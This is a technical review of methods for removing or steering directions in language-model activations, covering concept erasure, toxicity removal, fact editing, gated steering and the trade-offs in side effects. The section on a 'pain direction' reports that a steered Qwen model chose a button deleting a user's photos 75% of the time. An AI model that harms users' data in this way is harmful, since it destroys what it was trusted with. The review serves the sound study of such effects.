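Researchers find language directions by comparing texts. They can also start from the model's vocabulary and look for words that influence an answer without appearing in it. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider".

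*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) searches for such words in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position t changes the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position t′:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. It points in the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to write that token now or later. J-lens vectors are similar to the gradient g in the formula for side effects, except that they are averaged over many texts and g is computed for one text.

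The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, and despite its name it isn't a linear subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole residual stream, and projecting out their span could delete the entire activation. The definition therefore allows only a few vectors at once, typically up to 25, with non-negative weights.

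Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, give a small example. If we allow only one vector at a time, the "space" consists of three rays from the origin. Adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point between them that isn't on any of the rays. A linear subspace must contain such sums, so the smallest one that contains all three rays is the entire plane. So no single projection matrix P can remove the J-space.

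The researchers instead found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token and layer, and set the stream's projection onto each of them to zero. To avoid deleting words the model was about to write, they spared any token among the ten most probable next tokens in an unedited run. They made the edit at three strengths (light, medium and heavy) by varying the range of layers, and also tried random directions over the medium range.

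Accuracy fell most on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The unedited model answered nearly all of them correctly, but after heavy ablation it answered almost none correctly. On documents resembling the training data, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. Where the prediction did change, the model's output was still fluent, but it reflected what is common in general rather than what the passage implied. In one example, the affected prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

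The researchers then scored the ablated model on fourteen tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without any ablation.

| Result of heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near those of the unedited model | MMLU, finding an answer within a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Scores well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher |

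The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems. The model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think this is because the model no longer has to keep numbers in the J-space once it has written them down.

According to the paper, a model without its J-space can still speak fluently but struggles with complex internal reasoning. It stays fluent partly because the edit spares the words it is most likely to write next. Despite this fluency, the model gets worse at translation and summarising, losses that someone checking only MMLU and the grammar of the output could have missed.

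It is harder to say which of the losses are side effects. The researchers set out to show that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and that automatic processing doesn't, but they also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, every task the ablation harms is part of its target, so the ablation can't have side effects. Listing the flexible tasks before running the experiment would avoid this problem. In the ordinary sense of the term, worse translation is a side effect of an edit aimed at multi-step reasoning.

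In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their own experience while they ablated ten J-lens vectors over a narrower range of layers. Ablating more vectors or later layers tended to make the answers incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 became less coherent before its answers changed in any other way. In the three larger models they tested, the edit replaced language about feelings with a detached, mechanical style, while control edits of matched size left that language almost as frequent as before. The same change appeared when the models described how another person felt. In a check with short stories, language about experience again became rarer but graded quality fell only slightly, so a quality score alone would have missed most of the change in style.

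Another experiment in the paper helps explain why so much can survive an edit. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Naming a language and writing it therefore depended on different parts of the activations, at least in the eight passages they tested. The experiment swapped a component rather than removing one, but it fits the probe results, in which the language remained readable after the obvious directions were removed.

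### Toxic text and the mean direction

Target and side effects are easier to separate for toxicity, because researchers can measure the target on prompts that tend to provoke abusive text and side effects on everything else. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) removed a toxic subspace from a model's weights using ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). The method needs pairs of sentences, one ordinary and one toxic, and they used 500 pairs.

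For each layer, they subtracted the activation for the ordinary sentence from the one for its toxic partner. They then projected the mean activation of the ordinary sentences out of these differences, and took the top singular directions of the result: two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for the larger models. With P for the projection matrix of those directions, they replaced the last weight matrix W of each MLP block with

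(I − P)W

After this edit, the block can no longer write to the toxic subspace. The researchers edited only layers from the middle of the network up and did not change the attention blocks, so the unedited parts can still add a toxic component to the residual stream.

Labels matter little for finding these directions. Swapping the two sentences in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but the singular directions depend only on the squared components of the differences, which stay the same. When Uppaal and colleagues mislabelled half of their pairs, toxicity after the edit hardly changed. So the method finds whatever varies most within the pairs, and it removes toxicity only to the extent that toxicity is the main difference. In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded mostly to swear words, while the third and fourth seemed to represent general topics such as politics.

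Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, left the weights unchanged and edited the activations after the last layer. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts, ran a toxicity classifier on every continuation, and masked one token at a time to find those that made the text toxic. For each such token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final activation. The top singular directions of these gradients formed their subspace. While the model wrote, they replaced h with

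h − βPh

β is the strength of the edit, and β = 1 is full removal. They used 0.5 for Mistral-7B, which deletes half of the component.

Deleting a direction u has a side effect on an output of about −(u·h)(g·u), and the two methods start from different factors of this product. ProFS uses u·h, selecting directions along which toxic and ordinary activations differ. Singh and colleagues use g·u, selecting directions to which toxic words are sensitive. Neither choice guarantees that the other factor is small on ordinary text.

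Both studies measured toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. The table gives each score before and after the edit.

| Method and model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS, GPT-2 Medium | 48.00% → 26.83% | 29.70 → 32.50 | – |
| ProFS, Mistral-7B | 42.45% → 30.40% | 7.49 → 7.99 | 64.23% → 63.59% |
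| ProFS, Mistral-7B-SFT | 33.45% → 26.03% | 8.22 → 8.83 | 63.59% → 63.23% |
| ProFS, OPT-6.7B | 46.47% → 43.49% | 14.67 → 13.83 | 51.57% → 51.80% |
| ProFS, GPT-J-6B | 45.31% → 37.36% | 13.24 → 14.53 | 51.92% → 52.48% |
| Last layer, GPT-2 Medium | 54.25% → 53.93% | 30.01 → 30.16 | 43.34% → 43.31% |
| Last layer, Mistral-7B | 50.39% → 31.39% | 7.71 → 9.19 | 69.59% → 70.02% |
| Last layer, Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29% → 25.94% | 8.96 → 12.18 | 68.57% → 68.60% |
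| Last layer, GPT-J-6B | 50.89% → 36.21% | 13.35 → 15.31 | 55.37% → 55.32% |

The unedited models score differently in the two studies, so the two methods' rows aren't directly comparable. Singh and colleagues also ran ProFS in their own setup. On Mistral-7B, ProFS left toxicity at 34.78% and perplexity at 8.94, while their edit removed somewhat more toxicity but left perplexity slightly higher. On Mistral-7B-SFT, ProFS had a perplexity of 10.52, and their edit exceeded it by a wider margin. On GPT-J-6B, their edit left both toxicity and perplexity lower than ProFS did.

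ProFS raised surprise per token on Wikipedia text by between 0.06 and 0.09 in four models and lowered it by 0.06 in OPT. The last-layer edit raised it by 0.18 in Mistral-7B and 0.31 in Mistral-7B-SFT. Singh and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method works "without increasing perplexity", which their own results contradict.

Average accuracy barely changed, even in Mistral-7B-SFT, where perplexity rose by more than a third. All seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can miss damage to the model's writing, as MMLU did in the persona experiment. Dang and Ngo's removal of refusal directions also barely changed MMLU scores.

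The perplexity test was also fairly easy for ProFS. The method protects the mean activation of ordinary sentences, and Uppaal and colleagues took both those sentences and the held-out text for the perplexity test from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fiction or computer code might have a different mean, which the edit would protect less well.

Protecting that mean was essential. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped that step in GPT-2, the edit also deleted the mean direction, because it was the top singular direction of the differences. Toxicity fell to 9.91%, compared with 26.83% under the normal method, but perplexity rose to 94.89. This added 1.16 of surprise per token, compared with 0.09 under the normal method. The model continued one prompt with a fragment of code that it repeated until the end. By toxicity alone, the broken model looks better than the one edited normally,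 because repeated code symbols aren't toxic.

The strength of the last-layer edit also matters. In tests on Mistral-7B, perplexity stayed close to normal at small and moderate strengths but rose sharply from about β = 0.7, while toxicity kept falling. The table's results for that model therefore come from an edit well short of full removal, and they aren't evidence that full removal would be harmless.

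Singh and colleagues also tried a version for Mistral-7B that strengthens the edit when a classifier predicts toxic text. Toxicity fell to 28.60% and perplexity rose to 8.58, both better than with the constant edit at the last layer. Some of the constant edit's damage therefore came from changing text that didn't need it.

The sample outputs also show that the edit can change the subject of the text. One prompt begins with someone starting to think that "she's full". The unedited model finishes the insult and then repeats a sentence about not knowing what to do. The edited model writes "of it" and continues with a complaint about experts who say that the economy is recovering. The swear word and the repetition are gone, but the text is no longer about the woman. A toxicity classifier would score this as a complete success. We can't tell from a single sample how often the edit changes the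 subject, and neither perplexity on Wikipedia articles nor the seven benchmarks would measure it.

### A pain direction reduced to zero

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) found a direction associated with pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took the average activation on sentences about painful situations and subtracted the average on control sentences, which were about things such as anger, threats, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They then projected out of the result the main directions along which activations on the control sentences varied. They made one direction from sentences with a fixed template and another from more natural sentences.

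Adding the natural-sentence direction at moderate strengths made all 25 models write about distress and worthlessness after neutral prompts. In one experiment, a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned by the researchers chose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. Without steering, it never chose to delete the photos. It did so 75% of the time with the pain direction added and 13% of the time with random directions of the same length.

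Removing the direction had a much smaller effect. For their main test, the researchers projected it out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings. Because the stream is the sum of these writes, it then has no component along the direction at any layer, which measurements during generation confirmed. ProFS edits only some of the MLP blocks, so it does not guarantee this.

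The researchers also tried deleting the direction from the activations as the model ran, and removing a larger subspace built from the pain directions of several layers. The activations' component in the larger subspace also fell close to zero, but the edits to running activations did not work as intended. For instance, deleting a different direction at each layer reduced the tracked component by only about 40%. The researchers therefore trusted the weight edits and the removal of the larger subspace more.

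The test prompts were 100 conversations in which a user insults or manipulates the model, rejects its work or accuses it of wrongdoing. These conversations had produced the highest readings along the pain direction. The researchers compared each unedited model's answers with its answers under eight ablations, which removed pain, fear or negative-emotion directions, combinations of these, or a random direction. In 24 of the 25 models, the answers stayed essentially the same.

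The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes took hostility as a joke after the edit. When told that it thinks and feels nothing, it replied "That's a good one!" It made this kind of mistake in 6 of 100 conversations with the template direction removed, 17 with the natural-sentence direction removed and 26 with both removed. It made none when unedited or after the removal of the fear, negative-emotion or random direction. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect appeared in only one small model.

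The researchers are cautious about the other 24 results. Before the edit, the models mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no human feelings, so there was no visible distress for the ablation to remove. The results show only that removing the direction did not change those answers.

Adding the direction may have had a different effect from removing it because the component was small to begin with, which left little to delete. Alternatively, the same information may survive elsewhere in the activations, as it did for language. Retraining a probe on the edited activations could have tested this second explanation.

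The unchanged answers also don't show that the edit is selective, because all 100 conversations came from the categories where the pain direction was most active. Testing for side effects would require giving the edited models unrelated text as well, such as recipes, code or ordinary questions.

### Subspace size and the choice of tests

The table shows how much each edit removed and what the researchers tested. The last column gives a change that fewer or different tests would have missed, except for pain, where it gives what the ablation test could not detect.

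| Case | Part removed | Tests of the model's output | Change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Part of 1 to 32 directions in the middle layers, then strengthened again | Maths problems in eleven languages | Answers in the wrong language |
| Unspoken words | Ten directions at a time, chosen anew at every token and layer | Fourteen tasks, ordinary documents, stories | Worse translations and summaries despite normal MMLU scores |
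| Toxicity, weights | Two or ten directions, from MLP writes in the upper half | Toxic prompts, Wikipedia text, seven benchmarks | Broken text with a very low toxicity score |
| Toxicity, last layer | Part of a small subspace | Toxic prompts, Wikipedia text, seven benchmarks | Higher perplexity despite normal accuracy |
| Pain | One or two directions, or a small subspace | Hostile conversations | Any change in unrelated text |

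The number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to the damage. A retrained probe could still identify the language almost perfectly after 100 dimensions were removed, whereas including the mean direction in a small edit was enough to ruin GPT-2's text. The two results measure different things, but together they mean that a researcher can't judge whether an edit is safe or thorough from the number of directions it removes.

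The breadth of testing mattered more. Ablating unspoken words looks more damaging than removing the pain direction, and probably is, because it deletes ten directions chosen for being active at that moment. But it was also tested on fourteen tasks, several of which required the model to write at length, while the pain ablation was tested on one kind of conversation.

Several of the missing tests would have taken little extra work. Punglia and colleagues could have run their 37 edits on prompts unrelated to maths, to see whether the model also changed language there. Tagliabue and colleagues already had edited versions of 25 models and a random control for each. They could have tested these on the casual chats and factual questions they had written as controls for another experiment.

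## Removal methods built to leave other text unchanged

Researchers usually choose a subspace for its connection with the target, remove it, and test for damage to other text afterwards. Several methods instead build protection for other text into the edit. They make the smallest change that removes the target, leave chosen inputs unaffected, act only on tokens where a detector finds the target, or use subspaces that contain little else. Some of these methods come from research on steering or on correcting facts, but the same algebra applies to removal.

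### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to recognise a concept from activations and projects out the directions the classifier uses. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. Every round deletes more dimensions, some of which the model may use to process other text.

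*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) and compares it with INLP at removing part-of-speech information, divided into 18 classes, from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and after INLP a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. According to the paper, applying INLP to several layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish.

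Seventeen dimensions are enough because the paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score on a class depends only on that class's average activation, and under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, variation around the average never lowers the loss. If the averages are equal, a constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier. The averages of 18 classes differ along at most 17 directions. With two classes, only one direction has to be removed, as in the mildest of the language edits.

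Projecting out those directions would make the averages equal, but it can delete more than necessary. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 0.8y + 0.6z, where z is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, and the second is y, which measures a property unrelated to language and has mean 0 and variance 1. The French and English averages therefore differ only in the first coordinate.

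A French token with y = 1 has the activation (1.4, 1), and an English one has (0.2, 1). Projecting out the first axis turns both into (0, 1), which also deletes the 0.8 that came from the unrelated property y. LEACE turns both into (0.8, 1), because it replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second. Both edits remove all information about the language, but the average squared change is 1 for the projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

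The general formula is

r(h) = h − S⁺QS(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and S is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Q projects onto the directions in which the class averages differ after this rescaling, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE replaces the removed component with its average, so an activation equal to μ does not change.

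Among edits that multiply the activation h by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE satisfies the condition with the smallest average squared change to h. The proof covers every measure of squared length based on an inner product, including one that counts only movement along a single vector g. So if an output's gradient with respect to h is the same vector g in all text, LEACE also causes the smallest average squared side effect on that output. In a real model the gradient varies between texts, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

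The researchers then removed part-of-speech information from the input to every block in seven models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, each on activations that the earlier edits had changed. They compared this with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which satisfies the same condition with an ordinary projection but does not restore the mean. The table gives surprise in bits per byte for four of the models.

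| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Both methods prevent a linear classifier from detecting parts of speech, so the extra damage from SAL was avoidable. Some of that damage may come from deleting the mean and some from ignoring correlations between coordinates, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

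The remaining damage from LEACE is harder to interpret. The experiment removes part-of-speech information, which almost all text depends on, so none of the test text is unrelated. But losing this information can't fully explain the damage in Pythia 12B, because a predictor that uses only token frequencies also lacks it and still does better than the edited model. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

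The guarantee also applies only to linear classifiers on text like that used for the fit. Later MLP blocks are nonlinear, so they may still use information that a linear classifier cannot find. Averages that are equal on one set of texts may differ on another, as they probably did in the language experiment.

### Protecting a second property

LEACE keeps the total change small but does not know which parts of an activation matter most for other tasks. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, let the researcher name one property to protect. Their method, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), looks for the matrix P with the smallest average squared change that satisfies

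PΣ(h, z) = 0 and PΣ(h, y) = Σ(h, y)

Σ(h, z) is the covariance of the activations with the concept to remove, and Σ(h, y) is their covariance with the property to protect. The first condition is the one LEACE satisfies. The solution is

P = S⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀS

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions perpendicular to the concept. The columns of V span the whitened directions of the protected property and all directions perpendicular to both the concept and the property.

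Protecting a property closely tied to the concept being removed can distort other activations, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the concept's covariance points along (1, 0) and the protected property's along (1, 1). The only matrix that sends the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged maps (a, b) to (b, b). It moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), although (0, 1) has no component along the concept. If the protected direction is instead (1, 0.1), almost parallel to the concept, the matrix must map (a, b) to (10b, b), which moves (0, 1) to (10, 1).

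Holstege and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of three Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on facts, such as the difference between a waiter and a waitress, rather than on stereotypes about plumbers. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

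| Model | Score | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

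All three methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did, as Holstege and colleagues intended. In both Llama 2 models, however, it strengthened the factual effect by more than half, a larger change from the unedited model than LEACE caused. Preserving a covariance exactly therefore does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

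Protecting other information can also weaken the removal. For example, half of the people in a set of biographies might be professors, with men making up 70% of the professors and women 70% of the others. If an edit makes the average activations for men and women equal but preserves the difference between professors and others, gender must still be readable within at least one of the two groups. If men and women had the same average within each group, the overall average for men would be closer to the professors' average, because more of the men are professors, and the overall averages for men and women would differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore treats erasure within each class of a task as a separate requirement from erasure overall.

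### Leaving listed inputs unchanged

If a researcher can list the inputs that an edit must not affect, linear algebra can keep it away from them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use this to change facts in a model's memory. The last weight matrix W of an MLP block turns the block's inner activation k into its write, Wk. An edit replaces W with W + Δ. Fang and colleagues collect the inner activations k for facts they want to keep, find the projection matrix N onto the directions perpendicular to all of them (the null space), and use ΔN instead of Δ:

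(W + ΔN)k = Wk + ΔNk = Wk

The last step holds because Nk = 0 for every k on the list. The size of Δ makes no difference.

The same constraint works for removal. Suppose the edit deletes the first coordinate of an activation by adding (−a, 0) to (a, b), and we want to protect the activation (2, 1). The vector n = (1, −2)/√5 is perpendicular to (2, 1), and N = nnᵀ projects activations onto n. The constrained edit applies N to the activation, then subtracts the first coordinate of the result from the activation's first coordinate. N maps (2, 1) to zero, so the edit leaves it unchanged. N maps a target activation (2, −1) to (0.8, −1.6), so the edit subtracts 0.8 from the first coordinate and gives (1.2, −1). The unconstrained edit would have given (0, −1), so protecting (2, 1) also leaves in place part of what we wanted to remove from the target.

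If (1, 1) is also protected, no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both protected activations, so N is zero and the edit does nothing. Protecting activations also protects all their linear combinations, and the target is one of these, 3(2, 1) − 4(1, 1). In d dimensions, each protected activation that is not a combination of earlier ones uses up one dimension. A text of 4,096 tokens could therefore use up all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream at any given layer. Attention writes should leave more room for edits than MLP writes, which have a higher effective rank.

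In practice, researchers protect the listed inputs only approximately. Fang and colleagues use 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate the space to protect. The vectors for that many facts rarely leave any direction completely unused, so N keeps the directions along which the vectors' squared components add up to at most 0.01 (this sum is an eigenvalue).

After 2,000 edits to facts in Llama-3-8B, 98.9% of the edits had worked. The score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, while with MEMIT, an earlier method without the constraint, it fell to 51.6%. The constraint therefore helped considerably, but its guarantee did not cover many of the closely related facts. A fluency score based on the entropy of generated text fell only slightly, from 635 to 622, while MEMIT's fell to 437.

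In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained almost the same success rates and neighbour scores, but unlike in the original study, their edited models wrote incoherently. They suspected a fault in the published code for generating text and replaced that code, which improved the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. They could not determine whether the code or the edit caused the remaining incoherence. Until someone does, the probability scores are weak evidence that the edited models can still write coherently.

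The method also became less reliable after many edits in Llama-3-8B, where its success rate fell from 99% after 2,000 edits to 49% after 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. However, the success rate in GPT-J fell to 48% after 5,000 edits and was back at 98% after 10,000, which would be strange if the null space had filled up.

If the list of protected activations includes those at every token of the prompt, the edited model gives its usual probabilities for the first token of its answer. But the activation at that token may not be on the list, so the edit can affect the rest of the answer.

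*AlphaSteer* (2025) applies the null-space constraint to activations. It learns a matrix Δ and adds Δh to each activation h. The constraint keeps Δh close to zero on harmless prompts, while training makes Δh approximate the refusal direction on harmful prompts.

### When protection blocks the edit

The two-dimensional example lost part of its intended effect because the target overlapped with a protected activation. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found the same conflict in attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query vector q with the earlier token's key vector k, and the softmax of these scores determines how much attention each token gets. Steering the query by λr changes the gap between the scores of tokens i and j by

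λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d′

where d′ is the dimension of the query. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect on a softmax, so only these gaps matter. If r is perpendicular to every difference between keys, attention stays exactly as it was. But this kind of steering acts only through attention, so it then has no effect either.

Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version, removing from r the directions along which keys vary most in ordinary tasks. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variance eliminated most of the steering effect.

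The solution, SKOP, protects less. For each head, it finds the few tokens that together receive 80% of the attention in ordinary tasks. It then takes the differences between the keys of these tokens and those of the remaining tokens, finds the principal directions that hold 90% of the squared length, and projects those directions out of r. Steering can still move attention among the important tokens, or among the unimportant ones, but is much less able to move it between the two groups. SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads most at risk.

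The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4. The other columns are percentages, averaged over four steering tasks.

| | Corrigibility | Instructions | Science questions | Sentence completion | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Plain query steering | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
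| SKOP | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. In the maths problems, plain steering often made the model claim that a number in the prompt was missing, as expected if attention had moved away from it. The model also had to find facts hidden in long texts while a steering vector made it put its answers in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with plain steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

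The protected directions came from examples of the same kinds of task as the tests, which could have made the method look better than it is. But Luo and colleagues report similar results when they took the examples from a single domain. The method should also work for removal in queries, because one could project the protected directions out of u before projecting u out of q. Projecting u out of q changes the score gaps by −(u·q) u·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d′. An edit to the residual stream is harder to constrain this way because it changes queries, keys and everything else together.

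### Acting only where a detector finds the target

Removing a direction that overlaps with the common mean affects all text. A gate avoids this by switching the edit off where the target is absent. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, mix each token's original and edited activations in proportion to a gate s(h) between 0 and 1. If the edit projects out a subspace with projection matrix P, their formula becomes

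(1 − s(h)) h + s(h) (h − Ph) = h − s(h) Ph

The gate is a logistic classifier, with one for each layer:

s(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

DSAS trains a logistic detector to distinguish texts that show the unwanted behaviour from a control set of neutral texts, and uses its output as a gate that scales the edit at each token. If an ordinary token has a component of 10 along the removed direction and its gate is 0.02, the edit removes 0.2 instead of 10. A logistic function never reaches zero, so DSAS preserves nothing exactly, but the change shrinks as the gate approaches zero.

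The detector determines how well the method works. If it cannot separate the two sets at some layer, its output stays near 0.5, and the edit deletes about half of the component from all text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping such layers. They also train the detector on the average activation of each text, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, but apply it to single tokens. Rare errors can add up over a long answer. If the detector wrongly triggers the edit on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, 87% of 200-token answers contain at least one mistaken edit.

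Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gate improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving performance for several steering methods. They also report better results than three other methods that adapt to the input, including AlphaSteer. This agrees with the toxicity experiment on Mistral-7B, where an edit controlled by a classifier did better than a constant one.

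Luo and colleagues' comparison also includes CAST, a less successful gated method that steers only when the activations are similar enough to a chosen pattern. CAST raised the corrigibility rating only from 1.94 to 2.28, while accuracy on school maths fell from 75.2% to 41.8%. A gate that worked well would have left maths accuracy almost unchanged, so CAST probably steered on many of the maths problems. It probably also failed to steer on some of the prompts it was meant to change, although the scores alone don't prove either point.

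### Learning subspaces that are nearly independent

The methods so far are designed to limit the side effects of removing directions that contain other information besides the target. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) instead try to divide the activation space so that each part contains one kind of information. They start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat". A model can store such alternatives in overlapping directions without much interference, because only one occurs at a time, while features that often occur together need directions closer to perpendicular. Each group of alternatives could then have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

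Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, finds these subspaces without labels. It rotates the space with an orthogonal matrix R, cuts the new coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. Training adjusts R to minimise

the average over activations of Σₛ dist(Rₛh, Rₛh*)

where Rₛ keeps only the coordinates in block s, and h* is the activation nearest to h in that block.

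Suppose one property is either 1 or −1 along the first axis, another is either 1 or −1 along the second, and we have one example of each of the four combinations. On each axis, every example has the same position as another, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the examples lie at 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 on each axis, and the average distance rises to 0.71 per axis, or 1.41 in total. Minimising the total distance therefore recovers the axes that separate the two properties.

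Because the researchers don't know beforehand how many blocks there should be, they start with many small ones and merge any two that share too much information, measured by how much knowing the activation in one reduces uncertainty about the activation in the other.

In a small artificial network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn tested it on five pieces of information whose role earlier research had established, such as the previous token or the position of a name. They swapped one block at a time between two prompts and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when almost all of the effect comes from one block. Averaged over the five tests and three ways of scaling the effects, the learned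 blocks scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks made by clustering sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two arrangements of principal components and 0.21 for random blocks. Without rescaling, the autoencoder blocks scored higher than the learned blocks on two of the five tests.

These scores show that one block often holds most of the information about a target, but not that it holds little else, which matters more for side effects. In RAVEL's terms, the tests resemble Cause more than Isolation.

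Because the blocks are perpendicular, projecting one out leaves the activation's components in the others unchanged until normalisation rescales them, as it does after any deletion. Projecting out a block can still delete part of the mean shared by all activations. Adding a constant vector to every activation does not change the distances between them, so the training objective is the same wherever the mean lies. It is therefore better to replace a block's contents with their average than with zero.

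### Requirements and guarantees

The guarantees in the table apply to activations at the edited layer or to the output of one weight matrix. AlphaEdit's entry in the third column assumes an exact null space.

| Method | What the researcher must know | What stays exactly the same | Tests on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Labels for the concept | Components outside the removed subspace | Gibberish when applied to several layers |
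| LEACE | Labels for the concept, plus the mean and covariance of activations | The average activation | None; surprise on fixed text |
| SPLICE | The same, plus labels for one property to protect | The average activation and its covariance with that property | Choice of single words |
| AlphaEdit | A list of inputs to protect | The matrix's output on those inputs and their combinations | Good fluency scores at first, incoherent text in the reproduction |
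| SKOP | A steering vector and examples of ordinary tasks | Nothing | Ratings of behaviour, maths answers, retrieval from long texts |
| DSAS | Examples with and without the target | Nothing | Toxicity and fluency |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | A large sample of activations, without labels | Components in the other blocks, before normalisation | None; changes in the model's next-token predictions |

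A researcher could combine several of these methods. The gate in DSAS works with any edit, so it could apply LEACE only to tokens where the detector finds the target. The gate would leave unchanged most of the text that LEACE alone would change, and LEACE would keep the edits small where the detector was wrong to find the target. But LEACE's guarantee would no longer hold for the target, because the activations that the detector missed would still contain the concept.
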